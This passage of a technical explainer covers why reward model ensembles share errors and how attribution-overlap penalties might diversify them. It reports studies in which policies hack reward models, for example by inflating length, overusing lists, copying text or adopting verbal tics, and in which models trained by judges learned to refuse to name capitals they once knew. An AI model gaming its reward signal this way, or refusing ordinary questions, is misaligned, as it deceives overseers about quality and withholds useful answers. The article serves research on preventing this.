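# Training reward model ensembles to rely on different evidence with attribution-overlap penalties

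## Why do reward models in an ensemble make the same mistakes?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that estimates how much people would prefer that response. Developers train it on human preferences and then use it in place of human judges, because paying people to grade every response a language model produces in training would be too slow and expensive. The scores contain errors, and a language model trained against them drifts toward responses that the reward model scores too highly. The quality of its responses can then fall while their scores rise.

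One common defence is an ensemble, in which several reward models, called members, score each response and a fixed rule combines the scores. This helps only to the extent that the members err on different responses. Attribution-overlap penalties are a proposed way to make their errors differ. They add a term to the training loss that pushes each member to base its score on different parts of the input. Researchers have tried such penalties mostly on image and tabular classifiers, so most claims about what they would do for reward models are inferences. However, experiments on reward models themselves have shown that ensemble members make some of the same mistakes.

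### From preferences to reward hacking

The training data for a reward model are comparisons. Each one holds a prompt $x$, a response $y^+$ that an annotator preferred, and a response $y^-$ that the annotator rejected. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

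A gap of zero means a coin flip, and a gap of 2 means a probability of about 88%. Training adjusts the network to minimise the Bradley-Terry loss, which is the average negative logarithm of that probability over the dataset $D$:

$$L(r) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\Big]$$

The loss does not depend on why the annotator preferred one response. If the preferred responses in the data tend to be longer, the network can lower its loss by giving longer responses higher scores. Length is then a spurious cue, meaning a property that is correlated with preferred responses in the training data but does not make them better.

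The language model that the developer wants to improve is the policy, and there are two usual ways to optimise it against a reward model. In best-of-$n$ selection the policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy itself so as to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

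where the KL divergence measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\lambda$ sets the price of moving. Best-of-$n$ moves the output distribution too, by at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 3.2 nats (the unit of KL divergence) for $n = 64$.

Either method can end in reward hacking, in which the score rises but the quality it is supposed to measure does not. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure this systematically, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels and then optimised policies against the smaller models. The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. For best-of-$n$,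 the gold score followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, so it peaked at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$.

More preference data pushes the peak outward, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a larger version with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and found that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL budget. Under that law, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats of optimisation. Reward hacking also occurs in deployed products. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this verbal tic to a reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited,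 that signal gave higher scores to outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to outputs for the same problem without those words.

### Combining several reward models

The two most common rules for combining the scores of $k$ members are the mean and the minimum:

$$R_{\text{mean}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i(x,y), \qquad R_{\min}(x,y) = \min_i r_i(x,y)$$

Suppose four members of an ensemble give a bad response a score of 0 and the fifth gives it 10. The mean is 2, which may be enough for the response to win best-of-$n$ selection, and the minimum is 0. If all five give it 10, the mean and minimum are both 10, and any sensible rule that uses only the scores would also return 10. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, call this common-mode error, which averaging does not remove and optimisation can exploit.

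*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reported encouraging early results with ensembles of five in Gao's synthetic setup. The members had identical training data and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, which set the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. With best-of-$n$, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the preference labels were randomly flipped. Using the minimum of the members' scores led to no decline in gold score at any point tested, while using the mean did lead to a decline under noisy labels. Under reinforcement learning, the minimum prevented reward hacking only with a small KL penalty, one twentieth the size a single reward model required.

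These gains come from experiments with randomly flipped labels, which favour ensembles because the flips follow no pattern in the text that every member could wrongly learn. But human annotators have consistent preferences and make consistent mistakes, which every member can learn.

### Members that differ only by seed

The hope that ensemble members will make different mistakes depends on underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently on other data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and health-record prediction, where changing only the random seed affected how models performed on stress tests.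 The paper did not test reward models.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied this question for reward models in *Helping or Herding?*, which is still the central study of why such ensembles fail. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), varying only the seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size. From these they built two kinds of five-member ensemble. Members of a "pretrain" ensemble each had a different pretraining seed, while members of a "finetune" ensemble started from the same pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning. Two of the three tasks, summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR) and replying as a helpful assistant, used human preference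 data. The third used classifiers of factual consistency as the reward, so it is less directly relevant to reward models in the strict sense.

The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data, with a standard deviation below one percentage point on each of the two preference tasks. They differed more when they were used to select responses. Given 16 candidate summaries, two of the largest reward models picked the same winner 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 40% if they did not. Each reward model also overrated the summaries it picked, and models with the same pretraining seed shared much of that error. For the best of 64 summaries, the selecting model gave an average score of 2.88, models with the same pretraining seed gave 2.63, and models with other pretraining seeds gave 2.35.

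The benefit of an ensemble followed the same order. For ensembles whose members have 3 billion parameters, the table gives the share of prompts on which a larger reward model from the same research scored the selected response higher than one from the unoptimised policy.

| Reward signal | TL;DR, best of 64: mean | TL;DR, best of 64: minimum | Assistant, best of 32: mean | Assistant, best of 32: minimum |
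|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | – | 77.9% | – |
| Finetune ensemble | 87.3% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 78.8% |
| Pretrain ensemble | 90.0% | 88.3% | 81.6% | 79.2% |

The minimum did worse than the mean in every column. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to all of a member's scores for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. One member's scores can therefore be lower than another's by an arbitrary amount, and the minimum will keep returning the lower ones. Eisenstein and colleagues corrected for this with a small extra term that pulls the two scores in each training pair toward a sum of zero, but the mean still did better at this size.

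Ensembles began to fail under reinforcement learning, which moves the policy much further than best-of-$n$ does. The experimenters checked by hand for ways the trained policies differed from the preference data, and found several that every member of the pretrain ensemble had rewarded. Lists made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected assistant replies in the data, but about half of replies after training against the ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer stretches of the original post. On the factual-consistency task, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, which left fewer details that could be wrong.

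Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these shared mistakes to distance from the training data. Ensembles tend to show uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad training examples but too little far from the data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Strong optimisation moves a policy into that region. This explains where the shared errors appear, but not why five separately trained networks should extrapolate alike.

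Part of the reason is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to use the easiest predictive feature and ignore harder ones that predict equally well. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) demonstrated it with images made of two stacked halves. One class paired a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and the other paired a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck, so either half was enough to tell the classes apart. The networks used only the digit. Shuffling the digits across classes reduced their performance to chance, while shuffling the photographs had no effect. Ensembles did not help, because the independently trained networks all relied on the same easy feature and failed on the same cases.

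These experiments used small image classifiers and synthetic datasets, so applying the lesson to reward models is an inference. It fits the length result well, since preferred summaries in the TL;DR data were slightly longer than rejected ones and length is one of the easiest features of text to learn. But it fits the list result badly, because lists were no more common among preferred replies, so the members cannot have learned to favor them as a simple shortcut in the preference labels. The cause must be something else the members shared, such as their architecture, pretraining corpus or the comparisons they were trained on.

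### Evaluators from different model families

The reward model ensembles that Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues tested in 2023 consisted of closely related models. An obvious remedy is to combine models from different developers, and Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tried a version of this in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school mathematics without giving it the correct answers. For each solution, they asked four language models "Is the answer correct?" and used the average log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. The four were the Qwen model being trained and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families.

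Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising, as had happened with a single evaluator. The policy had settled into formulaic reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed whether or not the solution was right. This is stronger evidence of shared mistakes because the reward averaged log probabilities. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so one evaluator that firmly rejected these solutions would have pulled the whole average down. Outside information largely prevented the collapse. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator's prompt included the true answer for 10% of the training questions, and nearly so with 1%.

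Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, measured the overlap between families more directly. They trained two models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", using other language models as judges. When one of four judges from four laboratories rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. Strict judges would overlap somewhat by chance, but these judges were prone to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. After training on the majority vote of five judges, the two models refused to name 85% and 95% of these capitals that they had known before.

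Both experiments used prompted language models as judges, with no Bradley-Terry training. The members of a trained ensemble usually learn from the same set of human comparisons, which gives them a source of common error that the prompted judges lacked. This is a reason to expect that a trained ensemble would not behave better, although in principle it could.

### Training members to use different evidence

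Varying the seed, pretraining run or model family makes ensemble members different, but leaves to chance whether they rely on different evidence. The proposed attribution-overlap penalty trains them to do so directly. If one member already relies on response length, the penalty should steer the next toward something else.

This requires a measure of what a member relies on. An attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the model's output. The simplest attribution is the input gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to each input. For a reward model that computes $r = 3 \times \text{length} + 1 \times \text{accuracy}$, the input gradient is $(3, 1)$, so a small increase in length raises the reward three times as much as an equal increase in accuracy. An overlap penalty is a term added to the training loss that grows as two members' attributions become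 more alike, so a second member with a gradient near $(3, 1)$ would incur a large penalty. None of the reward model experiments above included such a term.

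## How does an attribution-overlap penalty work?

The best-known attribution-overlap penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between two members' input gradients, computed for every pair of members at each training example. This formula and its variants need only a numerical output that is differentiable with respect to the input, so they also apply to a reward model's score, but none of the papers that proposed them tested a reward model. The numerical examples again use the imaginary reward model that scores length and accuracy.

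### From forbidden inputs to independent members

The idea grew out of attempts to control what a single classifier uses. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let a user mark the inputs that should not matter for a prediction, and added this term to the loss:

$$\lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2$$

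Here $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the user marked input $d$ of example $n$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. The term is zero when small changes to the marked inputs do not change the log-probabilities. A developer who suspected that a reward model relied on length could mark length as irrelevant and train the model to ignore it.

That only works for cues someone already suspects. For other cases, the same paper describes a method called "find-another-explanation". It trains one model normally, then identifies that model's main inputs, defined as those whose gradients are at least 67% as large as the largest one for that example (typically 2–5% of all inputs). A second model is trained with a penalty on those inputs, a third with a penalty on the main inputs of the first two, and so on until accuracy falls or the gradients stop changing. If the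 penalty is strong enough, no two models share a main input.

If the first model uses every input, the marks cover all of them and the search ends after one round. Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2018) pointed out in *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification* that this happens even if the first model is a blend of several simpler rules that would each have worked alone. Training the models in sequence is also a weakness. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) tried it in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* with a gradient penalty on images made of several blocks, and each new model merely moved to another pixel of the same handwritten digit.

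The 2018 workshop paper instead trained all the members at once and penalised gradients that point in similar directions, rather than any use of the same inputs. *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* (Ross, Pan and colleagues, 2019) developed this into local independence training (LIT), the standard form of the penalty.

### Deriving the squared cosine

Many older ensemble methods reward members for making different predictions on the training examples. This trades accuracy directly for diversity, because the members are supposed to be right about those examples. In a reward model ensemble, two members that disagree about which response in a labelled pair is better cannot both match the label. LIT instead lets members agree on the training examples and trains them to respond differently when the input changes.

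Let $f$ and $g$ be two members and $x$ an input. The members are locally independent at $x$ if moving $x$ slightly in the direction that raises $g$ fastest leaves $f$ unchanged. Write $x_g$ for the point within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ at which $g$ is highest. The failure of independence is then

$$\text{IndepErr}(f,g) = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x_g) - f(x))^2\big]$$

Computing this exactly would require a search for $x_g$ at every training example, so Ross and colleagues approximate it. Over a short enough distance $g$ is nearly linear, and its highest point lies along its gradient:

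$$x_g \approx x + \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla g(x)}{\lVert\nabla g(x)\rVert}$$

A first-order Taylor expansion gives the resulting change in $f$:

$$f(x_g) - f(x) \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla g(x)}{\lVert\nabla g(x)\rVert} = \varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert\,\cos(\nabla f(x),\nabla g(x))$$

(The paper absorbs the length of $\nabla g$ into the step size, which leaves the plain dot product.) The change is zero when the two gradients are orthogonal, meaning that their dot product is zero. It is also small whenever $\nabla f$ is short, so a member could reduce it by becoming less sensitive to everything. Dividing by the length of $\nabla f$ closes off that option. Squaring makes a fall in $f$ count as much as a rise, and the result is

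$$\cos^2(\nabla f,\nabla g) = \frac{(\nabla f\cdot\nabla g)^2}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2\,\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2}$$

which runs from 0 for orthogonal gradients to 1 for gradients along the same line. For $k$ members $f_1,\dots,f_k$ the full training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m=1}^{k}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(y\mid f_m(x))\big] + \lambda\sum_{l<m}\mathbb{E}\big[\cos^2(\nabla f_l(x),\nabla f_m(x))\big]$$

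The first term is the ordinary prediction loss, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy training gives up for independence. In the LIT paper, each $f_m$ is the log-odds of a binary classification. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that $y^+$ beats $y^-$ are the score gap $r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$. The gradient of that gap with respect to either response is, up to a sign, the gradient of the member's score at that response. A developer could therefore use the Bradley-Terry loss for the first term and the members' scores in the second.

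The formula suits reward models for two reasons. The arbitrary offsets that hurt the minimum rule in Eisenstein's experiments would not affect the penalty, because they disappear from the gradient with respect to the response. Also, only the first term uses labels, so a developer could compute the second term on responses that no annotator has compared, including responses from the policy.

### What the squared cosine measures

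The squared cosine also has a statistical meaning. Add a little Gaussian noise $\delta$ to the input, independent and of equal variance $\sigma^2$ in every feature. To first order, $f$ changes by $\nabla f\cdot\delta$ and $g$ by $\nabla g\cdot\delta$. The covariance of these changes is $\sigma^2\,\nabla f\cdot\nabla g$ and their variances are $\sigma^2\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$ and $\sigma^2\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2$, so

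$$\text{Corr}(\Delta f,\Delta g) = \cos(\nabla f,\nabla g)$$

The penalty is thus the squared correlation between the members' reactions to small random changes. With a cosine of 0.6, one member's reaction accounts for 36% of the variance in the other's. Because both reactions are approximately Gaussian, zero correlation also means independence. Their mutual information is $-\tfrac12\ln(1-\cos^2)$, which is 0 for orthogonal gradients and 0.22 nats for a cosine of 0.6, and it grows without limit as the gradients approach the same line. LIT treats exactly opposed gradients as complete overlap because if $g$ always falls when $f$ rises, either reaction determines the other.

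Real edits to a response do not resemble this noise. Adding supporting detail, for example, makes a response both longer and more informative, so the two features change together. Ross and colleagues assume that an input can move in any direction and still look like real data, but they acknowledge that this is false for images. When the assumption fails, ensemble members can satisfy the penalty in directions that do not matter.

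The measure also depends on the units of the input features. Gradients of $(3,1)$ and $(-1,3)$ are orthogonal, but if the first feature is a length and its unit is doubled, they become $(6,1)$ and $(-2,3)$, and the squared cosine rises from 0 to 0.17. Ross and colleagues recommend standardising each feature first. This is simple for columns in a table, but how to do it for the internal features of a language model is less obvious.

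Another limitation is that the penalty constrains gradients only at the training inputs. If two members' scores curve sharply, their gradients can be orthogonal at one point and nearly parallel a short distance away. The bounds in *TRS* (2021) guarantee low transfer of adversarial examples between classifiers that have dissimilar loss gradients and are also smooth.

This matters for reward hacking because the shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found arose far from the training data. Teney and colleagues argue that the prediction loss fixes the members' outputs at the training points, and that different slopes make those outputs diverge as the input moves away. If so, members would disagree where reward model ensembles tend to be wrong together. But the argument relies on a first-order expansion around a training point, and a heavily optimised policy may move well beyond the range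 where that expansion is accurate.

### A worked training example

In an example pair, the preferred response is one unit longer and one unit more accurate than the rejected one, so either feature alone is enough to predict the preference. The first ensemble member has weights $(3,1)$ on length and accuracy, so its score gap is 4. It gives the preferred response a probability of 98.2%, and its Bradley-Terry loss is 0.018.

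The table shows four possible second members. Their weight vectors all have length $\sqrt{10}$, because a member could otherwise lower its prediction loss by scaling up its weights, which doesn't change the cosine. The total is the prediction loss of both members plus $\lambda$ times the squared cosine.

| Second member's weights | Probability of preferred response | Prediction loss, both members | Squared cosine | Total, λ = 0.1 | Total, λ = 1 |
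|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 98.2% | 0.036 | 1.00 | 0.136 | 1.036 |
| (1, 3) | 98.2% | 0.036 | 0.36 | 0.072 | 0.396 |
| (0, 3.16) | 95.9% | 0.060 | 0.10 | 0.070 | 0.160 |
| (−1, 3) | 88.1% | 0.145 | 0.00 | 0.145 | 0.145 |

Without a penalty, the copy of the first member and the member with weights $(1,3)$ tie for the lowest loss, and simplicity bias could easily lead training to favour length. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the member that ignores length has the lowest total. With $\lambda = 1$, the member that subtracts points for length has the lowest total, although it is the least confident about the training pair. The stronger penalty therefore favours a second member that uses length in reverse over one that ignores it.

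Training reaches such solutions through small steps. Suppose the second member has weights $(1,3)$, $\lambda$ is 1, and the first member stays fixed. The gradient of the squared cosine with respect to the second member's weights is $(0.288, -0.096)$, and that of its prediction loss is $(-0.018, -0.018)$. Their sum is $(0.270, -0.114)$, so a descent step of size 1 gives weights of about $(0.73, 3.11)$. The squared cosine falls from 0.36 to 0.27, while the member's prediction loss rises only from 0.018 to 0.021. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the same step would barely change the weight on length.

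If the second member started as an exact copy of the first, training would not separate them. The squared cosine would be at its maximum, where its slope is zero, and the prediction loss would push both members in the same direction. The members therefore need different starting weights.

The right value of $\lambda$ depends on the size of the ensemble, because the number of pairs grows from 1 with 2 members to 10 with 5 members and 78 with 13. In 2018, Ross and colleagues used 0.1 throughout and advised making the penalty about as large as the prediction loss at the start of training. For LIT, Ross and colleagues tried 16 values between 0.0001 and 10. On a hospital mortality task, they got similar improvements from 2 members with $\lambda = 1$ and from 13 members with $\lambda \approx 0.005$.

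The number of input features also sets a limit. At most $D$ gradients can be mutually orthogonal in $D$ dimensions, so a third member in the two-feature example would have to overlap with the others, and the three pairwise squared cosines would sum to at least 0.75. This limit would rarely matter for a reward model, because a language model's representations have thousands of dimensions, but the number of distinct cues that predict human preferences well is probably much smaller.

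### Orthogonal does not mean disjoint

The weights $(3,1)$ and $(-1,3)$ have a dot product of $3\times(-1) + 1\times 3 = 0$, yet both members use both features. If one takes absolute values before multiplying, so that nothing cancels, the normalised overlap is

$$\frac{|3|\cdot|-1| + |1|\cdot|3|}{\sqrt{10}\cdot\sqrt{10}} = \frac{6}{10} = 0.6$$

Gradients can be orthogonal without being disjoint only if the terms of their dot product cancel. The dot product has one term per input, so if some terms are nonzero, the sum can be zero only if some are positive and others negative. Two ensemble members with such gradients must therefore react in the same direction to at least one input and in opposite directions to at least one other. *DSReg* (2026), which uses a network's derivatives to separate the hidden factors behind its data, also distinguishes between orthogonal and disjoint, noting that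 orthogonal columns of derivatives "may share every row".

Ross and colleagues (2018) regarded this as an advantage and called local independence "more flexible" than disjointness. One of their test cases used the functions $2uv$ and $u^2 - v^2$ of two inputs $u$ and $v$. Their gradients, $(2v, 2u)$ and $(2u, -2v)$, are orthogonal everywhere, even though each function depends on both inputs. A method that gives each ensemble member a separate set of inputs could not recover both functions.

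A penalty that does enforce disjointness puts absolute values inside the sum:

$$\text{Overlap}_{\text{abs}}(f,g) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_i \left|\partial f/\partial x_i\right|\,\left|\partial g/\partial x_i\right|}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert\,\lVert\nabla g\rVert}\right]$$

No term can be negative, so the total is zero only if no input affects both members on the same training example. Even then, the members may use the same input on different examples. One could respond to length in short answers and the other in long ones.

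The formula has precedents. Guo (2016), in *Exclusivity Regularized Machine*, trained ensembles of support vector machines, a kind of linear classifier, and wanted to penalise the number of features that two members both gave weight to. A count has no useful gradient, so Guo replaced it with $\sum_i |u_i||v_i|$, where $u$ and $v$ are the members' weight vectors. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) describes a similar measure for networks that build images from separate objects. For each pixel and each pair of objects, the measure multiplies the sizes of the pixel's gradients with respect to the two objects, then adds up the products. The sum is zero only if each pixel depends on at most one object.

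*Diversifying Deep Ensembles* (Dereka, Karpukhin and colleagues, 2023) uses a different attribution method, Grad-CAM, which marks the regions of an image that support a given class. The penalty is the average cosine similarity between the members' Grad-CAM maps. Grad-CAM's last step sets all negative values to zero, so a cosine of zero means that two maps mark different regions, and the penalty does not need to take absolute values.

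Disjointness is not clearly a better goal than orthogonality for a reward model. Suppose a policy learns to write longer responses without making them more accurate. The average of the orthogonal members $(3,1)$ and $(-1,3)$ has weights $(1,2)$ on length and accuracy, so accuracy raises it twice as much as length does. The average of the disjoint members $(3.16,0)$ and $(0,3.16)$ weights the two features equally, so the policy would gain relatively more from length. Strict disjointness also allows only one member to respond to accuracy on any given example, even if annotators cared about accuracy most. Orthogonality lets both members value accuracy, but only if they disagree about something else.

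Orthogonality and disjointness also depend differently on the choice of features. Rescaling a feature can break orthogonality but never disjointness, since a zero stays zero. Rotating the feature space makes each new feature a mixture of the old ones, which preserves orthogonality but can break disjointness. Disjointness is therefore most meaningful when each input has a clear meaning, as the columns of a medical table do. The units inside a neural network often mix several properties, so two members that use different units may still rely on the same property.

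There is little evidence on whether the choice matters in practice. Teney and colleagues report that taking absolute values of the gradients, keeping only the positive parts, and keeping only the negative parts all worked about equally well, but that squaring the gradient entries did not work at all.

### Variants that favour opposed gradients

Other penalties are lowest when the members' gradients point in opposite directions. The simplest is the one Teney and colleagues adopted, the plain dot product

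$$\delta(f,g) = \nabla f\cdot\nabla g$$

where the gradient is that of each classifier's highest class score. Without normalisation, the members can lower the penalty by changing the size of their gradients as well as the direction. Members with similar gradients gain by shrinking them. Members with opposed gradients gain by enlarging them: $(3,1)$ and $(-3,-1)$ give $-10$, and doubling both gives $-40$. The formula has no minimum, so only the prediction loss keeps the gradients from growing.

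Teney and colleagues tried cosine distances and several more elaborate measures, and none worked better than the dot product. But Ross and colleagues found that normalising helped. The two groups used different data and architectures, and neither result shows which choice would suit reward models.

For their experiments on photographs, Teney and colleagues computed the gradient with respect to the features $h$ from a shared, pretrained network and multiplied each entry by the feature itself:

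$$\delta(f,g) = (h\odot\nabla_h f)\cdot(h\odot\nabla_h g)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. This compares how much each feature contributed to the scores, whereas the gradient alone shows how much a change in the feature would matter. A feature with a value of zero contributes nothing, however steep the slope.

Reward model ensembles could share a network in the same way, with a separate linear scoring layer for each member. A linear layer's gradient with respect to its input is its weight vector, so the LIT penalty would make the members' weights orthogonal. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) finds that orthogonal weights only partly restore the diversity of the members' predictions in image classifiers with this arrangement.

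The Gradient Alignment Loss of Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, favours opposition on purpose. They wanted to stop attackers from fooling a whole ensemble with one small change to an image. If two members' losses $J_a$ and $J_b$ have opposed gradients, a change that raises one lowers the other. The penalty combines the signed cosines of all pairs:

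$$\text{GAL} = \log\sum_{a<b}\exp\big(\cos(\nabla_x J_a,\nabla_x J_b)\big)$$

The exponential makes the penalty a smooth approximation of the largest pairwise cosine, so training concentrates on the most similar pair. With two members, the penalty is their cosine, which is ideally $-1$. Larger ensembles cannot reach $-1$ because three or more vectors cannot all point in opposite directions. The average cosine among $k$ vectors is at least $-1/(k-1)$, or $-0.25$ for five members, so the target moves closer to orthogonality as the ensemble grows.

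Kariyappa and Qureshi use gradients of the loss, while LIT uses gradients of the output. For reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss, the cosine between two members' gradients is the same either way. Each member's loss gradient is its score-gap gradient multiplied by a negative number, which reverses both vectors and leaves the angle between them unchanged.

Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2023), in *Input-Gradient Space Particle Inference for Neural Network Ensembles*, proposed a method called FoRDE that treats the members as particles that repel one another. It scales each member's gradient to length 1, giving $s = \nabla f/\lVert\nabla f\rVert$, and measures the similarity of two members with the kernel

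$$\kappa(s,s') = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2h}(s-s')^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-s')\Big)$$

Each training update then adjusts the members to reduce their summed similarity. The matrix $\Sigma$ sets how much each direction counts, and Trinh and colleagues choose it so that repulsion is strongest in the directions in which the training data vary most. The bandwidth $h$ adapts during training so that a pair at the median distance has a similarity of $1/k$, or 0.2 for five members. If all directions count equally, the kernel reduces to $\exp(-(1-\cos)/h)$, which keeps falling as the angle between the gradients grows from 90 to 180 degrees.

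The next table applies each formula to the same pairs of gradients. The FoRDE column uses $h = 1$ and weights all directions equally.

| Pair of gradients | Dot product | GAL (cosine) | FoRDE kernel | LIT (squared cosine) | Absolute overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical: (3, 1) and (3, 1) | 10 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Similar: (3, 1) and (1, 3) | 6 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| Orthogonal: (3, 1) and (−1, 3) | 0 | 0.0 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.6 |
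| Disjoint: (3, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0.0 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Opposed: (3, 1) and (−3, −1) | −10 | −1.0 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

Opposed gradients make sense as a defense against an attacker, because any small change that makes one member less accurate makes the other more accurate. They make less sense for a reward model, which has to guide a policy toward better responses. If two members had equal and opposite gradients, their average would be flat, and any real improvement that raised one member's score would lower the other's. Two linear members with opposite gradients could not agree on which response in a training pair is better, because reversing all the weights reverses the preference. Nonlinear members could agree on the pair and still have opposed gradients around each response.

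Even when the members' gradients are orthogonal, the policy can move in a direction that raises every score. With $k$ orthogonal gradients of equal size, a step along their average raises each member's score $1/\sqrt{k}$ times as much as a step of the same length along that member's own gradient, which is 71% as much for two members and 45% for five. This is the intended result if the shared direction improves real quality, but if it leads to a flaw that all the members reward, the penalty slows the policy's progress toward that flaw without blocking it.

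## What changes when the models score text?

As of December 2026, no published work appears to have trained language reward models with an attribution-overlap penalty. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) came closest, with a diversity term that acts on the members' weights. The members shared a frozen language model and differed in their LoRA adapters. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains a small correction $BA$, where $A$ reduces the layer's input to a few dimensions and $B$ maps the result back. The diversity term stacks all the members' $A$ matrices and rewards a large nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) relative to the stack's overall size. This ratio is highest when all the rows are orthogonal and equally long, so that each adapter reads different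 directions of the layer's input.

The diversity term improved accuracy only slightly, from 71.0% to 72.0%, when an ensemble of five Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters each predicted human preferences between assistant replies. On summaries, with much smaller models, accuracy was 69.7% with or without the term. Policies trained against the diverse ensemble's mean score still ended in reward hacking unless the experimenters also subtracted a penalty for disagreement among the members.

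We can infer little from this about attribution penalties. The frozen weights still process the whole input, so members with very different adapters can rely on the same words. Teney and colleagues object to weight penalties in general, because permuting or rescaling a network's weights can leave the function it computes unchanged. We therefore still have to infer how an attribution penalty would behave on reward models, and several features of text and preference training complicate that inference.

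### Gradients with respect to embeddings

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token cannot change by a small amount, so the score has no derivative with respect to it. But the model's first layer replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of perhaps 4,096 numbers, and a developer can differentiate the score with respect to those numbers. This gives each ensemble member one gradient vector $g_i$ for each token $i$. If the members use the same embedding table, the developer could join these vectors end to end and apply the squared cosine as before.

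When a token with embedding $e'$ replaces one with embedding $e_i$, the gradient $g_i$ gives a rough estimate of the change in score, $g_i\cdot(e'-e_i)$. The estimate is rough because even similar words can have distant embeddings. The squared cosine counts all directions in the embedding space equally, although most of them lead to no word.

Length is harder to handle because it was an input with its own weight in the two-feature example but is not a separate input when the models score text. The derivative holds the number of tokens fixed, so it does not directly show how the score changes when a response gets longer. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) note in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* that token scores suit cues that consist of particular words better than abstract cues such as syntax. The habits that every ensemble member rewarded in Eisenstein's experiments, such as lists,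 copied passages and longer summaries, are mostly abstract.

### Directions or tokens

A developer could also reduce each token's gradient to a single importance score, such as its length $\lVert g_i\rVert$, and compare those scores. If $g_i$ and $h_i$ are two members' gradients at token $i$, and $g$ and $h$ are the joined vectors, the two measures of overlap are

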